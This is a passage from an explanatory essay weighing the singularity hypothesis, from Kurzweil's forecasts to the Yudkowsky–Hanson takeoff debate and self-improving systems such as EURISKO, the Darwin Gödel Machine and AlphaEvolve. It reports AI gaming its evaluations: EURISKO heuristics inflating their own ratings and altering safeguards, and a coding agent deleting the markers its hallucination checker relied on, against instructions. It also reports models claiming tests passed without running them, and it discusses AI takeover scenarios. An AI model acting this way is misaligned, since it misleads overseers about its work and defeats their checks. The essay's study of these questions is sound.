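Kurzweil's main example is computing, in which he counts five successive technologies: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that it doubled every three years before 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the growth was double-exponential.

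This is good evidence that computing kept improving through several changes of technology, but much weaker evidence for a law. Four successful changes in one industry do not guarantee a fifth, and other industries have failed to find a new technology that continues their progress. Airliners became much faster when jets replaced propellers, but today's are no faster than those of the 1960s. Kurzweil's second kind of feedback also has a limit, because spending on any one technology cannot forever grow faster than the whole economy.

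Kurzweil's best-known prediction is that the twenty-first century will contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This requires only that the rate of progress double every decade. The figure is somewhat high, because he seems to have counted each whole decade at the rate reached at its end, which gives 20,460 years, while smooth doubling gives about 14,800. A larger problem is that progress has no unit, so the claimed rate is an impression of history rather than a measurement.

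Despite his association with the word "singularity", Kurzweil doubted that anything would become infinite. In 2001 he wrote that growth rates would remain finite, though "extraordinarily large". After working out the same equation himself, Ord found a 2003 discussion with Vinge and Moravec in which Kurzweil preferred a formula that gives double-exponential growth, because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

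His singularity is therefore the period in which change becomes too fast for unaided humans to follow. A double exponential has no natural point at which this happens, so the date depends on the threshold he chose. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date at 2045, when he expected machine intelligence to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence. He also predicted that by 2029 computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human.

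Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, but he has varied his descriptions of what will happen by then. According to the critical essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has repeatedly said that by 2029 an AI will be able to do everything any human can, which is far more than holding a conversation. For 2045, he now predicts that people will multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines.

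### Prices, milestones and the complexity brake

In 2005 Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. Nvidia's RTX 3080, a graphics card released in 2020 at $699, performs about 30 trillion standard calculations per second. That is about 43 trillion per $1,000, less than a two-hundredth of what he predicted. AI programs can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap but does not close it.

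The doubling time has not kept shrinking either. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in 2024 that the performance of AI chips per dollar rises by about 30 percent a year, which means it takes more than two and a half years to double. Over 25 years, growth at that rate multiplies performance about 700-fold, while the yearly doubling that Kurzweil saw in 2001 would multiply it 33 million-fold. Computing still grows exponentially, but the evidence no longer supports a double exponential. Human-level AI could still arrive by 2029, since better programs can make up for slower hardware, but the growth in hardware would then not explain the date.

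*Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity* takes Kurzweil's claim that progress will double in fourteen years and then again in seven, and keeps halving the interval until the fifteenth doubling takes only about eight hours. The paper rightly calls this absurd, but intervals that keep halving lead to a mathematical singularity after 28 years, which Kurzweil did not predict, so the objection rests on a misreading. The better criticism is that he gives no rule for when the halving should stop.

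Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies growth curves, argued that real growth always follows an S-curve. He also questioned the historical milestones on which Kurzweil's wider claim depends, such as the first cells, the wheel and the World Wide Web. In 2021 Modis calculated that, under the supposed trend, the previous twenty years should have produced about five breakthroughs as important as the transistor or the internet, but he counted none.

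People remember recent events in more detail, which can bias their choice of milestones. Somebody making a list in 1900 would have included the telegraph, the telephone and the light bulb, and would also have found that history was speeding up towards the present. Kurzweil answered in 2005 with fifteen lists by different compilers, which all showed the same acceleration. But the compilers lived at about the same time, so they could share the bias. Modis's own count is no more objective, since it takes time to recognise a breakthrough as historic.

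The economist William Nordhaus tried to avoid such judgements in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). If cheap computing were about to cause explosive economic growth, some signs should appear beforehand, such as faster productivity growth. His tests suggested that the singularity was not near. Much depends on whether computing can replace other inputs. If people still need land, energy and human labour, computing makes up a shrinking share of their spending as it gets cheaper, and further price cuts help less. But Nordhaus's data predate the present wave of AI, so they are a better test of Kurzweil's long-run trend than of what AI may do next.

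In 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves criticized the software side of the forecast. As quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that "the human brain is getting harder as we learn more", because closer study keeps revealing more variation between neurons. They called this the *complexity brake*. They argued that faster computers would not produce human-level AI by 2045 because science would not understand the brain in time.

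Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil Responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book. He mainly argued that the brain cannot be as complicated as Allen supposed. The genome contains the brain's design, and he estimated that the whole genome compresses to about 50 million bytes. This limits how much information the design contains, but even a short program can be very hard to work out from its behaviour. The genome also needs a living cell to produce a brain.

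AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* finds two routes in Allen's article besides understanding the brain: copying it and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen considered both unlikely by 2045. The assessment concludes that he gives too little evidence to decide, because he never measures how fast brain science or AI is progressing. Since then, AI built from scratch has advanced quickly with little help from detailed neuroscience. The complexity brake may well apply to the brain, but it has not slowed AI in the way Allen and Greaves expected.

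### Ord's generation time

Solomonoff, Moravec and Kurzweil all described growth with smooth curves. Ord objects that recursive self-improvement happens in rounds, because someone has to design a chip or train a model before it can contribute to the next round. Ord calls the length of one round the *generation time* and shows that it determines whether a mathematical singularity is possible.

If every round takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the total is finite too, however large the gains. Ord's theorem therefore has two conditions, and a mathematical singularity occurs exactly when both hold:

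1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who divided a journey into infinitely many steps.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up without limit.

Neither condition can make up for the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme cases. In the numerical versions used here, ability starts at 1 and the first round takes a year.

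In his first case, the *n*th round takes 1/*n* years and multiplies ability *A* by 2 to the power *A*. Ability goes from 1 to 2, then 8, then 2,048. After the fourth round, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. But the rounds do not shorten quite fast enough to produce a mathematical singularity. In the second case, the *n*th round takes slightly less time, 1 divided by *n* to the power 1.01 years, and adds only 1/*n* to ability. Ability reaches infinity after about a hundred years, but after the first fifty it has only reached about 70.

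So whether a process has a mathematical singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous or dramatic it would be. Ord warns that steady progress at ten times the human rate would bring many of the same dangers, even though it involves no singularity.

His result also shows that, contrary to a common inference, a measure's growth rate can keep rising without the measure becoming infinite at a finite date. Suppose some measure of AI rises by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, then 30 percent, and so on. It would rise about 310-fold in the first year and reach some 81 million times its starting value after two. This growth is super-exponential, but the measure is finite on every date. A shrinking doubling time does not prove that the measure will become infinite either. If each generation takes a year and the gains are twofold, fourfold and sixteenfold, the doubling time falls from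 a year to six months and then to three, although the generation time has not changed.

More generally, no measurement over a limited period can show whether a curve will become infinite, because that depends on all of its later course. Ord still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion. But he thinks AI companies should perhaps also have to report their generation times, especially for training new models. That would be useful even to people who don't care whether growth becomes infinite, because generation time limits how quickly outsiders can see and respond to each new system.

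### A minimum of one month

Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign the software around a model, such as its prompts and tools, in seconds, but these gains soon run out if the model itself stays the same. Better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades.

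The effect of a minimum is easy to see in the series of doublings. The table applies a minimum of one month.

| Doubling | Speed afterwards | Finished after, with no minimum | Finished after, with a one-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2nd | 4 | 36 months | 36 months |
| 3rd | 8 | 42 months | 42 months |
| 4th | 16 | 45 months | 45 months |
| 5th | 32 | 46.5 months | 46.5 months |
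| 6th | 64 | 47.25 months | 47.5 months |
| 7th | 128 | 47.6 months | 48.5 months |
| 17th | 131,072 | just under 48 months | 58.5 months |

The two series are identical for the first 46.5 months. The next doubling would take three weeks in the original series, but the minimum makes it and every later doubling take a month, so acceleration stops. When the original series reaches infinity at 48 months, computers in the other are 64 times as fast as at the start. Their speed keeps doubling every month, or growing about 4,000-fold a year, which is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth.

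A minimum doubling time of one month is a generous assumption for hardware. If the minimum were a year, speed would at most double annually, the rate Kurzweil reported for 2001. Whether the series leads to an explosion, meaning years of progress within months, therefore depends more on the minimum than on the feedback.

Ord expects the process to go through several phases. At first humans do the research and AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and growth becomes super-exponential. Once generation times can fall no further, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally it slows and levels off at some ceiling. He assumes that each round improves AI by the same percentage. If the gains shrank along with the generation times, the fast phase would be shorter or might never come.

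The ceiling may be lower than the highest possible intelligence. The best possible silicon chip may be far from the physical limits of computing, and the best possible neural network may be far from the best use of a given chip. Training data may lack information that nobody has written down. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments, and could not win every game or predict every chaotic system. An explosion could also stall earlier because of a flaw in the AI that started it. Different explosions might end at different levels, so it is unsafe to assume that any would produce an all-knowing machine.

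### Infinite scores

Ord's last warning is that whether a curve has a mathematical singularity can depend on what it measures. Replacing a measure with its logarithm can turn exponential growth into linear growth, but it cannot remove a singularity, because if a number grows without limit, so does its logarithm. Other changes of measure can. Suppose engineers score an AI by the average number of tasks it attempts per mistake. At an error rate of 1 percent the score is 100, at 0.1 percent it is 1,000, and at zero it is infinite. Measured by reliability, the last step is only an improvement from 99.9 percent to 100 percent.

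Physicists faced the same problem with black holes. The first mathematical description of a black hole had a singularity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the singularity at the centre.

Ord thinks that the time horizon, a popular measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, behaves somewhat like the number of tasks between mistakes. It could become infinite for a system that handles every routine computer task of the kind tested but still learns slowly or lacks originality. Much recent progress in AI has also come from training on tasks where a program can check the answer, and Ord doubts that even unlimited computing power would bring the same success on tasks without such a check.

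## One machine or many: the debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

The models in the last section represent progress as a single curve and leave out who owns the machines. Even very fast growth may do little to change the balance of power if every firm's machines improve together, but a single project could dictate terms to everyone else if only its machines improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson argued about this in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook* collects the posts, along with a transcript of a second debate in 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly. The mathematician Häggström (2013) summarises Yudkowsky's scenario as an escalating spiral, in which an AI that is good at building AI becomes able to take over the world within weeks or even hours.

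Yudkowsky argued that insights lead to more insights, and compared this to the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite for weeks with little visible effect. Once each fission caused an average of 1.0006 further fissions, the neutron intensity doubled every two minutes. The first AI project to cross a similar threshold might get so far ahead that a rival only months behind would never catch up.

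Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do nearly all mental tasks better than people, and that growth might speed up enormously, but he rejected what he called a "local explosion". *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a wiki biography, quotes his objection that one machine, built with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, would have to go within weeks from losing to a single human with ordinary tools to overpowering the whole world. He found this unevenness "implausibly extreme". In his view, most innovations are small, and large gains come from thousands of them, found by different people. Firms also buy what they cannot make well themselves and copy what works elsewhere, so a project that kept to itself would have to outpace everyone else combined.

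So both men expected growth far faster than anything in history. They disagreed about how much of it could happen in one place.

### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's main evidence is economic history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 2000) describes two million years of world output as three successive growth modes: foraging, farming and industry. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming and every 15 years under industry.

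Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred, which takes about eight doublings. At the industrial rate, eight doublings take 120 years, so another mode could plausibly begin within the next century. If growth sped up 67-fold or 250-fold, as in the last two transitions, the economy would double every three months or every three weeks. In *Testing My Growth Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson expects the transition to take no more than five years and the economy to then double every month or faster. He thought the most likely cause was brain emulation, because firms could copy emulated workers at will.

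The industrial revolution also supports Hanson's view that growth spreads. Britain industrialised first and became very powerful, but other countries copied its machines within decades and traded with it throughout. The rise of humans is a less reassuring precedent, because Neanderthals did not share in the gains.

Two transitions are a small sample, and the same data allow another reading. Hanson adapted estimates by the economist Brad DeLong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also used DeLong's figures in *Hyperbolic growth* to list how long each doubling of world output took. The first since the year 0 took 1,000 years, and later ones took 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 200-year doubling ended in 1765, before steam power could have made much difference. This looks more like gradual acceleration than a steady farming mode. But the doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years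 or more, a slowdown that fits a steady industrial mode better than continued acceleration.

More statistics may not settle the matter. In the discussion of *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a commenter who had built his own model of this history conceded that the data are very bad and that elaborate mathematics might add little to informal argument.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from brains

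Yudkowsky relied more on evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have mostly the same parts. The difference evolved in only a few million years, after hundreds of millions of years of simpler animal brains. Natural selection does not become more effective as the brains it produces become more intelligent, so if intelligence became much harder to improve near the human level, this last step should have taken far longer.

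Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) turned this into a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking power a mind gains by using the power it has to improve itself. He proposed that each side draw the curve of returns it expected, so that historical facts could rule out some of the curves.

Yudkowsky's most original argument concerns the energy brains use. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, so selection enlarges it only while the benefit of extra tissue outweighs the energy it needs. If the wiring had stayed the same, growth should soon have stopped at the size where the two balance. But brains kept growing for a very long time, so something must have kept raising the benefit of extra tissue, and Yudkowsky suspects it was better wiring. He warns against the simpler inference that brain size directly measures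 how intelligence scales.

Other causes are possible. Cooking made large brains easier to feed, and life in larger groups may have favoured people who could outwit others. Hanson emphasised culture, since a brain that can learn from others gains more from being large. The later record supports him, because people had brains of modern size for more than 100,000 years before farming, and technology changed very slowly for most of that time. High individual intelligence apparently did not produce rapid progress without a large stock of shared knowledge.

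### Bostrom's formula

In Bostrom's model, the rate of improvement is effort (*optimization power*) divided by difficulty (*recalcitrance*). In the table, ability and effort both start at 1 and recalcitrance at 4, so ability initially rises by 0.25 a year.

| Source of effort | Recalcitrance | Ability after 1 year | After 3 years | After 4 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, working at a constant rate | Stays at 4 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2 | 6 |
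| The system, in proportion to its ability | Stays at 4 | 1.28 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 148 |
| The system, in proportion to its ability | Falls: 4 ÷ ability | 1.33 | 4 | infinite | no value |
| The system, in proportion to its ability | Rises: 4 × ability² | 1.22 | 1.58 | 1.73 | 3.3 |

Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. After that, the effort going into improvement rises with the system's ability. Yearly gains keep growing unless recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system further, rises at least as fast as ability.

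Growth curves with the same shape can produce takeoffs of very different speeds. According to AI Impacts, Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. Exponential growth, as in the second row of the table, can produce any of these. A hundredfold increase takes 18 years at the table's rate, about seven months if ability doubles monthly, and a little over three days if it doubles every twelve hours.

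Recalcitrance is also hard to observe, because falling prices may simply reflect growing effort, as they did with chips. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* notes that in many industries costs fall as cumulative production rises, and production has grown exponentially.

Bostrom's formula describes a single system, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about how far one system would get ahead of the others. That depends on how hard the leader's improvements are to copy. If a follower can copy them with a quarter of the effort, the leader's advantage grows only if it applies more than four times the follower's effort. Hanson expected copying to be easy enough to keep the systems close in ability, while Yudkowsky expected the leader's effort to grow too fast for the others to keep up.

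### Christiano's test

Bostrom's durations have no agreed start or finish, so people could still dispute how fast a takeoff was after it had happened. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a measurable test, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

To double in four years, output must grow by about 19 percent a year. If it grows by 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent in successive years and then by 100 percent, it has more than doubled before the final year, so the takeoff is slow. If it grows by 3 percent every year until it doubles in a single year, the takeoff is fast.

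Christiano expects a slow takeoff. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build a slightly less capable AI first, and that AI would already transform the economy. He suggests it might produce growth of 50 percent a year, probably some years before anyone has the more powerful kind.

This would be slow only by comparison, since the fastest doubling on Christiano's list took 15 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* makes the same point about Tom Davidson's model, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. The review compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

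Christiano also wrote that a slow takeoff means AI affects the world sooner. Yudkowsky called this phrasing disingenuous in a 2021 comment on the essay. He objected that people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large effects at a later date, even if they come earlier relative to superintelligence.

A weakness of the test is that output may react too late. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues against relying on output, and a participant in the discussion argues that the point of no return may pass before observers recognise a new growth mode. New technology also takes time to spread. AI could improve gradually, as Christiano expects, but too quickly for firms to have four years to put the weaker systems to work. The test would then indicate a fast takeoff even though he had been right about the technology.

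Nothing has happened yet that could decide the test. Average income in the United States has grown by roughly 2 percent a year since 1870. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) discusses an economist's forecast that AI will add only modestly to growth in the medium term. If that forecast is right, the test will not be decided for many years.

### AlphaGo Zero, compute and data

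The two men resumed their argument in October 2017, when the company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero. This program learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol the year before.

Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero's success counted against Hanson. A fairly simple, general method had been enough, without the Go knowledge that people had built up over centuries, and DeepMind had not needed to trade components with other AI companies. Hanson was not persuaded. He argued that Go has simple rules that a program can know completely, and that a leap in one such game does not show that a single project could leap ahead in everything at once.

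AlphaGo Zero's success also owed less to insight alone than it seemed. OpenAI calculated in 2018 that training it had taken roughly 300,000 times as much compute as training AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the deep learning boom in 2012. AlphaGo Zero could produce its own data, but it had to play millions of games to do so.

The language models that followed fit neither man's picture well. In 2008 Hanson had praised Cyc, a project in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and Yudkowsky had dismissed it. Language models learn such knowledge from text with one general method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But millions of people wrote that text, and the training requires enormous data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. This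 counts heavily against Yudkowsky's idea of a small project with a decisive insight, though it does not rule out a large company with such an insight.

### How long a lead lasts

High costs have not so far left one rich company far in front. Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the lead between then and June 2026. They held it for a median of about seven weeks, and none held it for as long as a hundred days.

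The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that the lead "changed hands 17 times", but Epoch counts models, and a company's new model often overtakes its own earlier one. OpenAI led for more than six months straight, first with o1-mini for 96 days and then with o1 for 98. Some of the changes are also tiny. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score only half a point higher, although the margin of error for each is several points wide. The median of seven weeks therefore makes the lead look less stable than it was.

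Models that anyone can download are not far behind either. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best of these *open-weight* models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or six on a stricter definition of catching up. The average from January 2023 to October 2025 was three months. The true gap may be larger, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models.

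All this is much closer to Hanson's forecast than to Yudkowsky's. Several companies have stayed within months of each other through a period of very fast progress. But open models are falling further behind, and they are the easiest for everyone else to build on, so there is some reason for caution.

### A short lead at high speed

These figures come from a period when humans still direct AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI that can fully build its own successor as a future development. The intelligence explosion Yudkowsky predicts would begin at about that point, so a close race beforehand does not refute him. Fermi's reactor also gave little warning before it crossed the threshold.

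When progress speeds up, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability. If ability doubles every six months, a project four months ahead of its rival is about 1.6 times as capable. If ability doubles every two weeks, the same lead makes it about 400 times as capable.

Rivals would have AI researchers too, and if their work sped up equally, the lag might shrink from months to days. This depends on how much they can see of each other's models. Companies now learn a good deal from those models because they sell access to them. But a company might keep its best model private if it was worth more as a researcher than as a product, and its lead could then grow without appearing in any index of public models. The evidence since 2008 therefore supports Hanson about the period leading up to automated research, but we can infer much less from it about what happens afterward.

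Yudkowsky's more recent warnings depend less on whether there is one machine or many. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, describes the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025 as claiming that several companies are trying to build AI smarter than humans at everything, and that success would end life on Earth. If that is true, it makes little difference whether one company succeeds or five do. Hanson has remained sceptical of a sudden takeover by AI. By 2025 he was giving more attention to falling birth rates and what he calls cultural drift, which he fears could halt innovation.

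## Programs that improve their own code

Yudkowsky's scenario begins with a program that can rewrite itself. People have built such programs for more than forty years, and none has set off an intelligence explosion. The programs stopped improving for different reasons, and the recent ones got further than the early ones.

### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

The best-known early example of a self-improving program is EURISKO, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s and early 1980s. His previous program, AM, explored elementary mathematics with a fixed set of *heuristics*, or rules of thumb. It arrived at the idea of prime numbers, among others, but then stopped finding new ones, which Lenat blamed on the fixed rules. In EURISKO, heuristics could alter, combine or delete other heuristics, and each had a rating that rose when it contributed to something useful.

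In 1981 Lenat used the program EURISKO to design a fleet for a national tournament of the space-war game Traveller. EURISKO produced a swarm of slow, heavily armed ships and won, then won again the next year after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat reviewed the results and steered the search between runs, and he gave himself more of the credit than he gave the program.

EURISKO also produced heuristics that cheated. One reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable. The heuristics could change any safeguard in the program, so Lenat eventually made a small part of the code impossible for them to change.

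EURISKO's later rounds of self-improvement gained less than earlier ones. Lenat came to think that the program lacked ordinary knowledge of the world, and he started Cyc, which Hanson praised in his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky. In that debate, Yudkowsky said EURISKO's improvements led to too few further improvements, much like a pile of uranium below Fermi's threshold for a self-sustaining chain reaction.

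The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stricter design, the *Gödel machine*, in 2003. It starts with a formal description of its own code and hardware, its surroundings and a numerical goal. One part of the program works on the task while another searches for proofs. When the search finds a proof that a rewrite would serve the goal better than carrying on unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite. It can change any part of its code this way, including the part that searches for proofs.

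Such proofs are rarely available. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that they are impossible in practice without restrictive assumptions. For example, an extra testing tool may help a program that writes software, but it can also confuse the language model that has to use it. Whether it helps depends on how that model was trained and which tasks come up, and nobody has a formal description of either. A proof also depends on its assumptions, so a machine with a false description of the world could prove that a harmful change is beneficial.

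Engineers can prove narrower claims, for example that a simplified circuit computes the same results as the original. Such a proof guarantees that the change breaks nothing, but it doesn't show that the machine will be better at improving itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues replaced proof with testing. Their system improves *coding agents*, which are language models that can read, write and run code. Each agent consists of a model and a *scaffold*, the surrounding program that contains its prompts, tools and working procedures. Agents can rewrite the scaffold but not the model. One round works as follows:

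1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents, which at first contains a single, deliberately simple one.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent writes this improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 test tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on the main benchmark the most promising agents attempt another 140.
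5. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Agents with high scores and few working offspring are more likely to be chosen as parents. By the paper's formula, among agents with no offspring, one that solves half its tasks is about ten times as likely to be chosen as one that solves a fifth. Once an agent has four working offspring, its chance falls to a fifth of what it was. Weak agents always have some chance of being chosen, because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

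The main experiment ran for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in open-source Python projects. The share of tasks solved rose from 20 to 50 percent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The first agent could only view or overwrite whole files. Later agents could view selected lines, replace a single passage, try a task several times, and use a model to pick the best attempt.

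These are sensible improvements, but human programmers had already built agents that performed about as well. Among open-source agents whose results the benchmark's organisers had checked, the best solved 51 percent of the same SWE-bench tasks. The experiment shows that a program can improve itself from a simple design to roughly the level of good human designs. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would improve it further.

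They also ran versions of the system with one part removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The parent is always the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The archive keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

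The third row matters most for the singularity hypothesis. In that version, agents get better at coding, but the agent that improves them stays the same. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 24, so most of the gain did not require self-improvement. But its progress tapered off quickly, and the full system's additional gain is evidence that better agents also made better changes, which is the feedback Good's argument depends on.

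The comparison is somewhat unfair because a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000 and took two weeks, while each of the two main control runs cost about $10,000. The scores are also somewhat inflated, because the system picks the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, which partly rewards luck. The best Polyglot agent scored 38 percent on the sample but 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark.

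Zhang and colleagues also moved the finished scaffolds to other models. The SWE-bench scaffold raised the score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a newer model, from 19 to 59.5 percent, a larger gain than in the original run. But the Polyglot scaffold, which had evolved with OpenAI's o3-mini, added only about one point to the score of either of two Claude models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the starting scaffold solved 32 percent of Polyglot, slightly more than o3-mini with the best scaffold, so switching models could have raised the score more than running the whole process did.

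### Cheating on the tests

In a separate experiment, the team tried to stop the agents from making up tool results. Language models sometimes write "all tests passed", for example, without having run any tests. To catch this, the team added special markers to the record of every real tool use, and a checking program looked for the same markers in text the model had made up. Agents could score up to 2 points.

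One agent scored a perfect 2 after only two changes in its ancestry. It had removed the markers the checker relied on, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker found nothing although the fault remained. The best agent that had not cheated scored 1.67. The team had hidden the checking code from the agents, which cheated more often when they could see it. Lenat had faced the same problem with EURISKO. In the main experiment, the team inspected the records and found no agents that had hard-coded answers to particular tests.

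People had set the tests, the model and the rules for choosing parent agents, so the agents could improve only their own code. Zhang and colleagues suggest that letting the system evolve its own search rules could take exponentially more computing power.

Later systems have relaxed some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by all its descendants instead of its own score, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, and has improved in more than one domain. EURISKO's heuristics could also change how the system modified itself, but Hyperagents uses a far more capable model.

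### AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes a system that Google DeepMind built to improve programs whose results a computer can score. People supply a starting program, mark the parts that may change, and write the scoring function. In each cycle, AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs and their scores from a database and gives them to one of Google's Gemini models, which proposes edits. AlphaEvolve then runs the edited program, scores it and stores the result. It runs easy tests first and rejects bad programs early to save computation. The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

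AlphaEvolve's most famous result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best comparable method, which dated from 1969, needed 49. The team also tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and beat it in about 20 percent. Many of the gains were tiny. In one geometry problem, the record rose from 592 spheres to 593.

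AlphaEvolve does not change its own main program, although Gemini can revise some of the instructions in its prompts. It is a case of recursive self-improvement because Google also used it on the software and hardware behind Gemini.

| What AlphaEvolve worked on | Result |
|---|---|
| Assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres | Recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources |
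| A *kernel* (a small program for one basic operation) used to train Gemini | 23% faster on average, which shortens Gemini's training by 1% |
| An arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips | Removed some unnecessary bits, which later design tools also caught on their own |
| Code that runs a language model on graphics chips | Core operation 32% faster, steps before and after it 15% faster |

The kernel is a good example of Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If a 23 percent speed-up shortens training by only 1 percent, the kernel must account for roughly 5 percent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would save only about that much.

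A saving of 1 percent is also small compared with ordinary progress. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. At that rate, training time halves about every nine months, which is a 1 percent saving every four days. The comparison is rough because GPT-2 is far smaller than Gemini.

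The time saved may matter more. Tuning a kernel used to take engineers several months, and AlphaEvolve reduced this to days of automated experiments. If engineers spend that time on harder problems, the benefit could be much greater than 1 percent, though nobody has measured it. Novikov and colleagues call the gains from the loop as a whole "moderate" and say that an improvement takes months to reach the next version of AlphaEvolve.

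A more capable Gemini would probably make AlphaEvolve more capable. AlphaEvolve works better with a better language model and needs only thousands of suggestions from it, whereas its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions from small models and did not benefit from larger ones. In return, AlphaEvolve has mostly made Gemini cheaper to train and run, which helps to produce a better model only if Google spends the savings on one.

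People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics and found that they spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions. They often realized what they had failed to specify only when they saw the first results. Sometimes a scoring function is impossible to write, which Novikov and colleagues call the main limitation, since many experiments in the natural sciences cannot be simulated or automated.

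Other groups can copy the method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that equals or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. This supports Hanson's view that useful innovations spread, although Google's rivals cannot copy its data centres as easily.

### Automated experiments on model training

Ord counts experiments by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, among the minor examples of AI helping to improve AI. In March 2026 Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a short program that lets a coding agent experiment with training a small language model. The agent edits the training code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts text better than before. Karpathy reported that in about two days the agent tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level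 of GPT-2 by 11 percent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

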